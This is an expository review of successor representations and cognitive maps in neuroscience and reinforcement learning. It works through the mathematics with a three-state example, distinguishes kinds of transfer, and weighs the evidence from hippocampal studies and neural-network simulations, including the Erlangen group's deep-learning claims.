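# Successor representations and cognitive maps as a route to better generalisation in learning systems

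## Successor representations, cognitive maps and four kinds of transfer

The successor representation is a table of predictions about where an agent will go. For each situation the agent can be in, the table lists how many times the agent can expect to visit every situation from then on, with later visits counting for less. Peter Dayan, a theoretical neuroscientist, introduced it to machine learning in 1993. Neuroscientists have since used it as a model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports navigation and memory, and engineers have built versions of it into artificial agents. It is appealing because it separates predictions about where the agent will go from knowledge of which situations are rewarding, so the agent can keep its predictions when the rewards change.

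A cognitive map is an internal model of how places or concepts relate, which lets an animal or machine find routes and make inferences that go beyond its direct experience. The idea is older and looser than that of the successor representation. Some researchers have proposed that successor representations, together with architectures that build cognitive maps, could help artificial systems carry knowledge between tasks where deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) fails. Whether the evidence supports this proposal depends a good deal on what changed between the tasks.

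### The terms of reinforcement learning

Both ideas are easiest to state in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses rewards to learn how to act. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) begins with an agent that interacts with an environment and looks for the way of acting that brings the largest expected sum of rewards.

The *state* of a rat in a maze is its situation at one moment, here its position. An *action* is something it can do in that state, such as turning left. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, which may be fixed ("always turn left") or involve chance. The *dynamics* of the maze determine which state follows a given action in a given state. A *reward* is a number that measures how good or bad a state is for the rat at that moment, such as 1 for a corridor with a food pellet and 0 for an empty one. The standard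 theory also assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the rat's earlier route.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. A *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), sets how much less. With γ = 0.5, a pellet worth 1 counts as 1 now, 0.5 if it is one step away and 0.25 if two steps away. The *value* of a state is the total discounted future reward the agent can expect from it under a given policy. Because value depends on the policy, a corridor next to the food has little value for a rat that always turns away from the food.

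Learners can work out values in two classic ways. A *model-free* learner stores one value per state and corrects it from experience. After each step, it adds the reward it received to the discounted stored value of the new state, then subtracts the stored value of the previous state. The result is the *temporal-difference error*, and the learner adjusts the previous state's value by a fraction of this error. A *model-based* learner instead stores the dynamics and the rewards, and computes values from them when it has to choose.

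A model-based learner can answer almost any question about the future, but the computation may be long, whereas a model-free learner answers immediately but can answer only the question it has prepared for. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor representation as a compromise between the two, in which the agent stores the answers to certain questions about the future in advance, giving up some flexibility for speed.

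### Place cells, grid cells and Tolman's map

The psychologist Edward Tolman popularised the phrase "cognitive map" in a 1948 article, "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". One of the findings behind it was latent learning, in which rats that explore a maze without any reward still learn its layout, as they show once food is available. Tolman wrote that the rat's nervous system turns its inputs into a "tentative, cognitive-like map of the environment", and that this map determines what the animal does.

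Most later writers take this as an early claim that rats carry a model of the maze in their heads. But the philosopher Tyler Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (2025) that the maps were metaphors for the causes of behaviour, and sometimes actual diagrams of them, and that Tolman remained a behaviourist who made no claim about inner representations. As evidence, Delmore notes that Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again in the remaining twelve years of his career. On Delmore's reading, the literal sense of the term dates from the 1970s, above all from a 1978 book by John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, who placed the map in the brain. Current research uses the term in this literal sense, whatever Tolman intended.

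That sense became plausible in 1971, when O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found *place cells*, neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in one particular part of its surroundings. Other researchers later found *grid cells* in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many locations, spaced regularly across the whole environment like the points of a lattice, so grid cells may supply something like a measure of distance. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* that place cells encode a successor representation, so that their activity reflects where the animal is likely to go as well as where it is.

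### The table and how an agent learns it

Suppose that an environment has a finite list of states and that the agent follows one policy throughout. Policy and dynamics together fix the probability of moving from any state to any other in one step. Write these probabilities in a square table T, with a row for the state the agent leaves and a column for the state it reaches. Multiplying T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and T to the power t gives them for t steps. The successor representation M adds all of these up, with the usual discount:

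M = Σₜ γᵗTᵗ = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

Here t runs from 0 upwards, and I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It is the term for step zero, when the agent is certain to be in its starting state. Because γ is below 1, the terms shrink fast enough for the sum to settle at (I − γT)⁻¹, the inverse of I − γT. The entry in row s and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an agent that starts in state s.

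Values follow in one line. The reward that the agent expects t steps from now is the probability of being in each state at that time, multiplied by the reward there and added up over states. Discount these amounts, add them up over time, and the rewards come out as a common factor:

V = MR

R is the list of rewards, one for each state, and V is the list of values. To find a state's value without simulation, the agent multiplies each entry in that state's row by the reward of the corresponding state and adds up the results.

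In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) arrived at this table by asking which other states a lesson should spread to when an agent learns something about one state. Dayan's answer was those with similar successors. Two spots on either side of a wall may be a few centimetres apart but lead to quite different places, so what the agent learns about one should not spread to the other. Dayan wrote the sum without a discount; it stays finite because the journeys in the paper end at a final state.

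An agent rarely knows T at the outset, but it can learn M directly. The sum above obeys a simple recursion, M = I + γTM: the visits expected from a state are one for the state itself, plus the discounted visits expected from wherever the agent goes next. Each observed step from a state s to a state s′ gives one sample of the right-hand side, and the agent corrects its estimate for every column j:

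M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η [ 1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j) ]

The term 1(s = j) equals 1 when j is the state the agent has just left and 0 otherwise, and η (eta) is a learning rate, which Stachenfeld and colleagues set at 0.1 in most of their simulations. The bracket is again a temporal-difference error. It has the same form as the model-free learner's error, except that visits replace rewards and there is one error for each state instead of a single one. The rule contains no reward term, so an agent can learn the whole table in a maze without food. That makes the successor representation a natural candidate for explaining latent learning.

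### Three states in a line

The smallest useful example has three states, A, B and C, in a row. The policy is always to move right, so the agent goes from A to B to C and then stays at C forever. The discount factor is 0.5.

An agent that starts in A is there once, which counts 1. It visits B one step later, which counts 0.5. From the second step onwards it is in C, which counts 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + ... = 0.5. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

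| Starting state | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 2, as it should, because the agent is always in some state and the discount weights 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … add up to 2.

If C has a reward of 1 and the other states have none, then R = (0, 0, 1) and the values are the last column of the table: 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. If the reward in B then rises to 3, R becomes (0, 3, 1). The value of A becomes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, the value of B becomes 3 + 1 = 4, and the value of C stays at 2. The agent has to learn the new reward in B, but it doesn't have to relearn M.

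A model-free learner would need more experience. It had stored the values 0.5, 1 and 2. One visit to B corrects the value of B, but the value of A stays at 0.5 until the learner walks from A to B again. In a long maze, the correction has to spread back along the whole route in this way.

Learning M itself is slow in the same way. If the table starts full of zeros and the learning rate is 1, which works because the example has no randomness, the agent's first walk from A to C fills in only each state's entry for itself. Its long stay in C brings C's entry close to 2. On the second walk, the row for A gets its 0.5 for B, and the row for B gets close to its 1 for C. The row for A gets its 0.5 for C only on the third walk. Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, found the same order in a simulated network of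 spiking neurons that learned a track of four states. Entries on the diagonal came first, and those for more distant states came later because each depends on the entry for the next state.

Papers differ on whether to count the current state. Carvalho and colleagues start counting at the next state, so the rows of the example become (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 2), and the values exclude the current state's reward. The theory is the same, but numbers from papers that use different conventions are not directly comparable.

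### Four kinds of change

An agent that reuses what it has learned can face at least four kinds of change, and researchers call all of them "transfer". The small line of states is enough to show how they differ. In the table below, the old M is the M the agent learned while always moving right.

| What changes | In the example | Values from the old M (A, B, C) | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
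| Rewards, with the same policy | B starts to pay 3 | 2, 4, 2 | 2, 4, 2 |
| The goal, so that the agent needs a new policy | The reward of 1 moves to A, and the agent may go left, go right or stay | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0.5 |
| Layout or dynamics | The reward of 1 is in C, but a door between B and C has shut | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| The surroundings, with only their relational structure in common | Three new states X, Y and Z in a line, with a reward of 1 in Z | None | 0.5, 1, 2 for X, Y, Z |

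When rewards change but the policy does not, the successor representation formula guarantees exactly the correct values for that policy. This is useful, but the agent has only updated its estimate of how much reward its current behaviour will earn, and has not yet changed that behaviour. A model-based agent would also get these values right, so success here shows only that an agent is doing better than a model-free learner.

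A new goal usually calls for new behaviour, and the old table can then give the wrong values. Suppose the agent is in C when the reward moves to A. The best plan is to walk left and stay in A, which makes C worth 0.5. The old table shows no visits to A from either B or C, because the old policy never went left. Both states therefore get a value of zero, and the agent has no reason to move.

How serious this problem is depends on how the agent behaved while it was learning. If it had chosen at random between left, right and staying put (staying where it was if it hit an end wall), its table would have given values of about 1.58, 0.33 and 0.08 for A, B and C. These are all too low, but they rise towards A, so an agent that always moves to the better neighbour would get there. Random exploration does not remove the problem, however. If the reward is 4 in A and 1 in C, the same table gives values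 of 1.92 for C and 1.67 for B. An agent in C would therefore stay there for a total of 2, although walking to A is worth 3. Carvalho and colleagues accept that values from an old policy are not exactly right after a change of reward, and call them a good first guess. The results of an experiment on new goals can therefore depend heavily on whether the agent learned its predictions by wandering at random or by pursuing some other goal.

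If the layout changes because the door between B and C shuts, a model-based agent that bumps into the door corrects one row of T and recomputes everything else. In M, the rows for both A and B are now wrong. In a longer corridor, the row of every state from which the agent used to pass through the door would be wrong too. Bumping into the door corrects the row for B, but the row for A still predicts visits to C until the agent has walked from A to B again.

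Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, use this weakness to tell learning methods apart. They sort Tolman's maze experiments into those that change the rewards, such as latent learning, and those that change which places connect, such as blocking a passage to force a detour. Without further practice, a model-free learner fails both kinds of test, while a model-based learner passes both. The original successor representation passes the first kind but fails many of the second. An animal or machine that finds the detour at once must therefore use more than a stored M.

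M fails here even though it is built from T. Carvalho and colleagues explain that the table discards information about individual transitions. This is a little too strong for an exact table, from which we can recover T using T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. But this T describes transitions under the old policy, which in the example does not include the result of a step to the left. The learning rule does not perform this inversion in any case.

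The last kind of change is the most demanding. The states X, Y and Z are new and may look nothing like A, B and C. They also form a line, and under the same policy their table would contain the same numbers. But the old M doesn't help, because its rows and columns belong to A, B and C, and nothing in it indicates that X corresponds to A. If the new line had four states, the table would also be the wrong size.

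*Goal transfer* means reusing knowledge when only the rewards change, whether or not the agent needs a new policy. *Structural transfer* means reusing knowledge about how things relate when the environment's states or appearance are new. A changed layout falls between the two, since the states are familiar but some of the connections between them have changed.

### Predictions about states, and relations without them

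The hope of better generalisation thus combines two ideas with different roles. A successor representation is a prediction specific to particular states under a particular policy. It is stored as a table with one entry for each ordered pair of states, so a thousand places require a million entries. Large environments therefore call for successor features, which make the same prediction for features that many states share. This eases the problem of size and lets the agent treat states alike where their features are alike, but features do not by themselves identify which state in a new maze corresponds to which state in the old one.

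A cognitive-map architecture may store relations separately from the things they relate. Someone who understands that "older than" is an ordering, and who hears that Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cal, can conclude that Ann is older than Cal without having heard the two compared. They can make the same inference about three strangers. A machine that works this way needs one store for the ordering, another for who occupies each position in it, and a way to connect the two for new people. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a neural-network model of the hippocampus and its neighbouring cortex, is one such design.

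A system said to have a "cognitive map" could have either of the two. Bono and colleagues call the successor representation itself a cognitive map that contains predictive information, and in one sense it is, since it reflects walls, one-way streets and the agent's habits. It measures how long the agent usually takes to get from one place to another, which may have little to do with the distance between them. But it doesn't store the arrangement of places separately.

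A system can combine the two. An agent that recognised X, Y and Z as another line of three states could copy its old table across and have correct predictions before taking a step. Recognising the shared structure would be the difficult part, and the successor representation doesn't help with it. An experiment that moves the food around one familiar maze therefore tests only stored predictions. To test the reuse of structure, the experimenter has to replace the states and keep their arrangement.

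## What studies of brains and behaviour support

Few neuroscience studies of successor representations test transfer to new surroundings. Most compare hippocampal cell activity with the entries of M, the table of expected discounted visits, while an animal moves around a familiar enclosure. In a smaller group of experiments, mostly with people, researchers change the rewards, the states or the connections between them, then measure what the learner can still use.

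### Place fields as columns of the table

*The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) proposes that each place cell stands for one state. The cell fires in proportion to how often the animal can expect to visit that state from where it is now, with later visits discounted. The activity of all the cells at one moment is therefore a row of M, and a single cell's *place field*, its pattern of firing across all locations, is a column.

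In the earlier line of three states, with the policy of always moving right, the column for B is 0.5, 1, 0. The cell for B therefore fires at half strength in A, at full strength in B and not at all in C. A cell that signalled only closeness to B would fire equally in A and C. The theory thus predicts that if an animal always runs along a track in one direction, the cells' fields will stretch backwards, towards where the animal came from. Researchers had already recorded this in animals that ran the same way along a track many times.

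The successor representation and the conventional view of place cells both predict that an animal wandering at random in an open room will have round place fields that fade with distance. Their predictions differ only where walls or habits shape the animal's movements. Stachenfeld and colleagues compared their successor account with two others, one in which firing depends on straight-line distance and one in which it depends on path length around obstacles. Real place fields become distorted near barriers, which counts against straight-line distance but not against path length. The backward stretch of place fields counts against both, because neither depends on the animal's policy.

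The theory also fits recordings by Alvernhe and colleagues, who blocked a path in a maze like Tolman's with a barrier, forcing the animals to take a detour. Place fields near the barrier changed much more than those far away. The successor matrix M changes in the same way, because discounting limits how far the effect of a blocked passage spreads.

The theory only partly explains how rewards affect place fields. Hollup and colleagues trained animals to swim around a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform. The segment containing the platform had the most place field centres, and the segment just before it had the second most. The theory predicts this order, since the animals linger at the platform and always approach it from the same side. But it also predicts larger fields near the platform, and Hollup and colleagues found fields of roughly the same size everywhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues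 accept that their account of rewards is incomplete.

The states in M need not be places. Schapiro and colleagues showed people sequences of abstract images grouped into clusters, where each image was usually followed by another from its own cluster. In brain scans, images in the same cluster produced similar hippocampal activity, and they also have similar rows in M. In another study, people moved around a virtual city where teleporters joined some distant places. Hippocampal activity reflected both the distance between two places and the time it took to travel between them.

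These findings concern what the hippocampus represents, and the animals did not have to use their predictions to solve a new task. The data already existed when Stachenfeld and colleagues built their simulations, and the agreement between the two is mostly qualitative. The simulations also generally gave the agent the best policy in advance instead of having it learn one.

Newer work links place cells less directly to M. Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki (2026), in *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*, point out that existing models assume a fixed and even spread of place fields, although real fields cluster around rewards and objects. Their simulated network first forms place-like units from entorhinal signals about space, context and motivation, then turns these units into successor features. The simulated fields cluster around objects in two-dimensional rooms and around rewards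 on one-dimensional tracks. This fits the recordings better, but the clustering may come from the context and motivation signals rather than from the predictions.

Evidence that the hippocampus anticipates the future is not necessarily evidence for M either. Petrova (2026), in *Hippocampal neurons shift their activity backward in time to anticipate rewards*, describes a study in which reward signals in the mouse hippocampus shifted earlier as the mice learned a task. Ordinary temporal-difference learning of values also shifts reward signals earlier, and M contains no rewards.

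### Grid patterns as eigenvectors

In the second half of the theory, Stachenfeld and colleagues propose that grid cells encode the eigenvectors of the table M. An *eigenvector* of a table is a pattern of numbers over the states that changes only in size when the table multiplies it. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its *eigenvalue*. For an animal that wanders around an open room, the eigenvectors of M are waves that rise and fall across the floor, some broad and others fine.

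M inherits its eigenvectors from T, the table of one-step transitions. If T multiplies a pattern v by λ (lambda), then t steps multiply it by λᵗ, and adding up the discounted terms gives

Mv = v / (1 − γλ)

The discount factor γ changes a pattern's eigenvalue in M but not the pattern itself, so one set of grid cells could serve predictions over short and long horizons. Broad waves have values of λ close to 1. If a broad wave has λ = 0.9 and a finer one has λ = 0.5, the broad wave's eigenvalue in M is about 1.4 times the finer one's when γ is 0.5, and about 2.9 times when γ is 0.9. Predictions that reach further ahead therefore rely more on the broad waves.

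These patterns may be useful to an agent that has only half learned M. The agent can rebuild M from the broad waves alone, which removes noise and fills some of the gaps. Stachenfeld and colleagues showed in a simulation of several connected rooms that this brings a noisy M closer to the correct one. Unlike smoothing by straight-line distance, this method does not blur predictions across walls. The agent can also use the same eigenvectors to find doorways, which make convenient intermediate goals.

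The theory accounts for several effects of an enclosure's shape on recorded grids. Krupic and colleagues found that grids line up with the walls of a square enclosure but vary more in orientation in a circular one, and that the grids in the two halves of a trapezoid differ. The eigenvectors show the same effects. In a maze of parallel corridors, both real grids and eigenvectors break up into patterns that repeat from corridor to corridor.

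The match fails in rectangular rooms, where an eigenvector can have wide spacing in one direction and narrow spacing in the other. Real grids have about the same spacing in every direction. Dordek and colleagues had a similar problem when they extracted wave patterns from simulated place cells with ordinary round fields. They obtained evenly spaced, hexagonal grids once they required all values to be zero or positive and no longer required the patterns to be independent. Stachenfeld and colleagues conclude that their theory needs extra constraints like these. Dordek's result also shows that grid-like patterns can arise from place fields that encode no predictions.

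The physical link between entorhinal cells and place cells is better established than its mathematical form. Lykken, Kanter and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible and predictable reorganization of place fields*, stimulated the same entorhinal cells in an animal on consecutive days and saw similar changes in place fields each time. Place fields therefore depend consistently on entorhinal input, which is compatible with the input consisting of eigenvectors but also with many other schemes.

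### Changed rewards and changed routes

Behaviour shows more directly what animals and people can reuse. In latent learning, how much an animal benefits from earlier exploration depends on how it explored. Karn and Munn let some rats explore a maze in trials that ended at the empty place where food would later appear. These rats afterwards learned faster than rats that had explored for the same length of time but whose trials could end anywhere. Both groups learned faster than rats that had not explored.

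A successor representation should show this sensitivity, because M depends on the policy the agent followed while learning it. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) tested this idea in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, using a neural-network version in simulations of an open grid of 100 squares and a maze like Tolman's. The agents had 50 trials without reward and then 50 with a reward at the goal. Exploration that ended at the future goal helped later learning more than random exploration, exploration that ended at a wrong location, or no exploration.

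To imitate the time that rats spent shut in the goal box, Menezes and colleagues had the agent rehearse a step from the goal to itself. This raises the expected visits to the goal, so some of the advantage may come from the rehearsal and not from the routes the agent took. The maze stayed the same and only the reward was new, so this is goal transfer. A learner with a full model of the maze would also have benefited from exploring.

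Ida Momennejad and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish the use of a stored M from the use of a full model (*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, 2017). Each of the 58 participants played twenty short games. In each game, they first learned two sequences of three images, each ending in a reward. For example, if P leads to Q and then to R, which gives a reward of 10, while U leads to V and then to W, which gives a reward of 1, people learn to prefer starting at P.

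In the second phase, the participants saw only the last two images of each sequence. In the *reward revaluation* games, the payments swapped, so that R now paid 1 and W paid 10. In the *transition revaluation* games, the payments stayed the same but the connections swapped, so that Q now led to W and V led to R. Either change made U the better start. The participants then had to choose between P and U, which they had not seen since the first phase.

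Russek and colleagues used these two kinds of change to tell learning methods apart. A model-based learner copes with both changes and a model-free learner with neither. A learner that relies on M copes only with the new payments, since its row for P still predicts R. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* explains that before such comparisons, researchers traditionally took success in either condition as a sign of model-based learning.

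People adjusted their preferences more after rewards changed than after transitions changed (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). They also took longer to answer after transitions changed. Neither a model-free learner, a model-based learner, nor a weighted mixture of the two produces this asymmetry.

But M alone doesn't fit the results, because people also adjusted well to the new transitions. Their scores were far above those in control games where nothing had changed (t(57) = 9.05). Dividing the t statistics by the square root of the number of participants gives about 0.4 standard deviations for the advantage of reward over transition revaluation and about 1.2 for the adjustment to new transitions, so the effect that suggests the use of M is the smaller one. Momennejad and colleagues could account for the pattern by adding together the ratings of a successor-representation learner and a model-based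 learner. They note that other combinations are possible, such as one in which the brain updates M by rehearsing remembered steps between phases.

Participants took no longer to learn the new transitions than the new rewards in the second phase, which makes it less likely that transitions are just harder to learn. In a second experiment, people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle and again adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. In another condition of that experiment, only the payments changed, but this also changed the best choice in a later room. M should fail there too, since it stores visits under the old policy.

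Together, these experiments are reasonable evidence that people store some long-range predictions. But the images stayed the same throughout each game, so the experiments did not test whether people can use what they know in new surroundings.

### The same arrangement with new pictures

In *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models*, Mark, Moran and colleagues (2020) replaced the states but kept their arrangement. Participants learned graphs, networks of pictures in which a link between two pictures meant that one could follow the other, without ever seeing a graph drawn out. In a hexagonal graph, every picture had six neighbours in a regular lattice without boundaries. In a community graph, the pictures formed densely linked clusters, with a few connecting pictures between them.

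On the first day, one group of 30 people learned two hexagonal graphs and another group of 30 learned two community graphs. On the second day, both groups learned a hexagonal graph with new pictures. They saw only separate pairs of neighbours in a jumbled order, and the experimenters left out many of the pairs. The participants then said which of two pictures was closer to a target. In the critical questions, both pictures were equally far from the target according to the links participants had seen, but one was closer if they filled in a missing link.

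The people who had learned hexagonal graphs the day before got 54% of these questions right, while the others got 50%, which is chance. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.016 in a one-tailed test). It came from a subset of participants who scored very reliably above chance, while many others showed no sign of transfer. The task was hard, with 36 pictures and no feedback on these questions, so the result shows only that some people can transfer this kind of structure.

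A plain successor representation cannot produce the effect. A table from the first day has no entries for the new pictures, and one learned from scratch on the second day contains only routes through links the agent has observed. In simulations by Mark and colleagues, such agents did worse than chance on the critical questions.

Smoothing helps with the second problem. When Mark and colleagues rebuilt the table from its seven most informative eigenvectors, as the grid-cell theory suggests, the agent could fill in missing links and scored above chance. But this agent cannot explain the difference between the two groups of people, because it works only from the current graph and would score the same whatever it had learned the day before.

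Mark and colleagues propose that people store the form of a graph apart from its pictures, an idea also built into the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. In their model, the agent has a set of basic patterns for each family of graphs. It works out which family and size fit the new observations, and separately learns which picture occupies which position. For hexagonal graphs, the basic patterns are eigenvectors of the transition table, the same kind of pattern that Stachenfeld and colleagues assign to grid cells. The model therefore uses the mathematics of the successor representation, but for reusable forms instead of predictions about particular states. Mark and colleagues supplied the families of patterns themselves, so the model doesn't explain how anyone learns them. They also say that further experiments must establish whether people use such patterns.

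In the second experiment, with 20 people in each group, everyone learned a community graph on the second day. Those who already knew this kind of graph reached their targets in fewer steps and spent less time studying each pair. They also chose connecting pictures more often, even when this took them away from the target. They may therefore have carried over a habit of heading for the connecting pictures rather than knowledge of the graph's structure.

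Brain stimulation has since provided causal evidence about where relational inference happens. In *Causal role of human hippocampus in relational structure learning and inference* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026), Pan, D'Ambrogio and colleagues studied 36 people who used known relational structures to infer new relationships when their environment changed. Whole-brain scans showed consistent representations of the structure in the hippocampus. The team then directed ultrasound through the skull at the hippocampus in 20 people, which disrupted their inferences. An earlier conference abstract by Pan (2025) reports that the hippocampus represented the transitions and the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, represented the goals.

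That division resembles the separation of T from R just as closely as it does the separation of M from R. Disturbing the hippocampus shows that people need it for this kind of inference, but not whether it stores single steps, long-range predictions or an abstract form.

### A rival account of planning

M adds up visits over time, so it does not record when they happen. In the line of three states, suppose that C gives a reward of 1, but only on the agent's next step. An agent in A cannot reach C in time, so the true value of A is 0. But M includes the agent's whole later stay in C (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.5), so multiplying M by the rewards still gives A a value of 0.5.

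In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) propose a network in which each neuron represents one location at one future moment, such as "at the door in three steps". Neurons excite each other if they represent neighbouring locations at consecutive moments, and inhibit each other if they represent different locations at the same moment. The network receives the agent's present location and the reward expected at each place and time. Its activity then settles into a stable pattern that represents a whole route. They call this model a *spacetime attractor*, after the term "attractor" for a pattern towards which a network's activity tends.

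Researchers compared the spacetime attractor with a temporal-difference learner and a successor representation on four tasks. All three could reach a goal that never moved. When the goal changed between trials, the temporal-difference learner failed but the successor representation succeeded. Only the spacetime attractor did well when the goal moved during a trial or when rewards varied freely over place and time.

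The comparison shows a real limit of M, but the choice of methods to compare matters, because a learner that searched through a full model step by step could also handle rewards that change over time, though more slowly. Jensen and colleagues accept this and present their network as a complement to the other methods. In their view, the hippocampus may use the successor representation when rewards change occasionally, while the prefrontal cortex handles rapid changes.

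They also trained general-purpose recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the network, on the task with freely varying rewards. These networks developed the same kind of solution without it being built in. The connections between their representations of successive moments matched the layout of the environment with a correlation of 0.91, against 0.72 for other layouts. Networks trained on mazes whose walls changed in every trial performed nearly as well as networks trained in a single maze. The networks in changing mazes received the wall positions as an input, which suppressed steps blocked by a wall. They therefore adapted to changed layouts of familiar locations, but were given each change in advance.

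In the assessment published with Jensen and colleagues' paper, the journal's editors call the evidence for the mechanism "compelling". That evidence consists of simulations and their agreement with earlier recordings of sequence memory. New recordings are still needed to establish whether the prefrontal cortex plans in this way, and the paper lists specific predictions they could test.

### From neurons to machines

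Resemblance to the brain is weaker support for a machine-learning method than it may seem, as a dispute over grid cells shows. Several groups trained networks on *path integration*, the task of tracking one's position from one's own movements, and found units with grid-like activity. They took this as a sign that grid cells arise naturally from solving the task.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained many networks that differed in design details, and found that nearly all learned to track position but few developed grid-like units. Whether grids appeared depended heavily on how the modeller had encoded the position that the network had to report. Grids needed target signals with a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition, a shape that the task itself did not require.

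Sorscher and colleagues, who had trained some of the earlier networks, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that their published theory had already stated the conditions for hexagonal grids, and that grids appeared reliably when, and only when, those conditions held. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that this confirmed their point, because the conditions came from the researchers and not from path integration. They also disputed how well the theory predicted the results of training.

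Both sides accept that path integration alone doesn't guarantee grids. They disagree about whether the extra conditions needed to produce grids are reasonable assumptions about the brain or were chosen to get that result. For an engineer, the more important finding is that networks without grid-like units could do the task.

A likeness to neurons still shows that a network can form a given kind of representation, and it can suggest designs worth trying, such as reusable patterns for whole families of graphs. But different computations can produce similar patterns, as with Dordek's grids, so place-like activity like that which researchers in Erlangen found in their networks does not establish that a network will generalise. Human flexibility also lends little support to M in particular, because the people in these experiments coped with changed transitions and carried a graph's form to new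 pictures, and M alone does neither.

A better test is to remove the brain-like units and measure what the network can no longer do. In a simulation described in their preprint, *Causal necessity of human hippocampus for structure-based inference in learning*, the ultrasound team disabled the units that carried relational structure, which disrupted the network's inferences. That network evidently relied on those units, though a network of another design might have managed without them.

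## The simulations behind the claim about deep learning

The claim about deep learning comes from *Neural network based successor representations to form cognitive maps* (Stoewer, Schlieker and colleagues, 2022), by a group at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg supervised by Patrick Krauss and Andreas Maier. The group trained small neural networks on a room, a maze and an artificial language. In the abstract, they call successor representations and cognitive maps "a promising way to overcome some of the short comings of deep learning" on the road to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities. Critics such as Gary Marcus had described these shortcomings. The paper ends with a weaker claim, that the approach "might be a further step".

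The February preprint, *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language* (Stoewer, Schlieker and colleagues, 2022), already contained both sentences. The July journal version adds accuracy figures but does not change the claim.

### A room, a maze and forty words

The room is a ten-by-ten grid of 100 positions. The network has one input unit and one output unit for each position, and a hidden layer of 100 units. Stoewer and colleagues drew a random position and then a random neighbour 10,000 times, and trained the network to predict the neighbour from the position. The network therefore learned only T, the table of one-step transitions. The researchers then calculated M from the learned T with the usual formula, stopping after ten steps.

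The network named the right neighbour about 14% of the time, compared with 1% for pure guessing. This is about as accurate as possible, because the neighbour was random. In the middle of the room, each position has nine possible successors, so the best achievable accuracy is 11%. Positions along the walls have fewer successors, which raises the average over the whole room to about 13%. The successor matrix M calculated from the network's transition matrix T was almost identical to the correct one, and it had the place-like fields and grid-like eigenvectors that Stachenfeld and colleagues' theory predicts for any correct M in such a room.

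But the task is easy. Each position enters the network as a row of zeros with a single one, so nothing in the input indicates which positions are close together, and the network has no basis for predicting anything about a position it has never seen. At best, it can reproduce how often each neighbour followed each position in training, which a program could calculate by counting. The network has 20,000 connection weights for a table of 10,000 entries, although about 30 hidden units were enough.

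The maze copies the one Alvernhe and colleagues used to study detours and has 94 usable states on a 15-by-15 grid. Here the network was a deep Q-network, a standard model-free form of deep learning, which output actions and learned from rewards placed where the food trays had been. Stoewer and colleagues then converted the action probabilities into transitions between states and calculated M from those. The resulting fields stretch along the main corridor and towards the food, and largely leave out the side arms.

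The agent did not use M to find the food, so its success in the maze came from ordinary deep learning. The results also cover only one layout, which lacks the original experiment's blocked path.

The artificial language has 40 words in five classes: ten adjectives, ten verbs, ten nouns, five pronouns and five question words. Its grammar allows three constructions: adjective then noun; pronoun, verb, adjective; and question word, pronoun, verb. Every word within a class is equally likely. The network learned from 5,000 examples and predicted the next word with about 8.5% accuracy. The stated ceiling was 10%, and chance level was 2.5%.

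The network made one clear mistake. It predicted adjectives after nouns, which no construction allows. A likely reason is that nothing follows a noun in this grammar, but the network's output probabilities must add up to 1, so it had to predict something. The mistake carried over into M.

When Stoewer and colleagues plotted each word's row of the table as a point on a plane, the words clustered by class, although the network had never received the class labels. The grammar gives all words of a class the same successors with the same probabilities, so their rows in the correct T are identical, and any method that learns T well will group them. The clusters were tighter for T than for M, which here extended two words ahead, so predicting further ahead blurred the word classes.

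None of the three simulations included a second task. Each network learned one environment, and the researchers checked the result against the correct table for that environment. In the room and language simulations, they also set every reward to 1. Each row of T adds up to 1, so V = MR then gives every state the same value. The simulations therefore did not test the main advantage of M, which is that it can be reused when rewards change.

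The simulations could have tested goal transfer by moving the food trays, and structural transfer by changing the vocabulary but keeping the grammar. Stoewer and colleagues speculate that structural transfer may help a person who knows one language learn a similar one, because the brain can reuse much of its map. Their network could not do this as built, because new words would need new input and output units with untrained connections.

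### Maps of animals and categories

In later work the group described each state by its features, which gives a network some basis for handling inputs it was not trained on. Stoewer, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network based Formation of Cognitive Maps of Semantic Spaces*, mapped 32 animal species, each with seven features such as height, number of legs and whether it has fur. They made transitions more probable between species that were more alike. A "successor" in this map is therefore a similar animal, and M records similarity rather than anything that happens over time.

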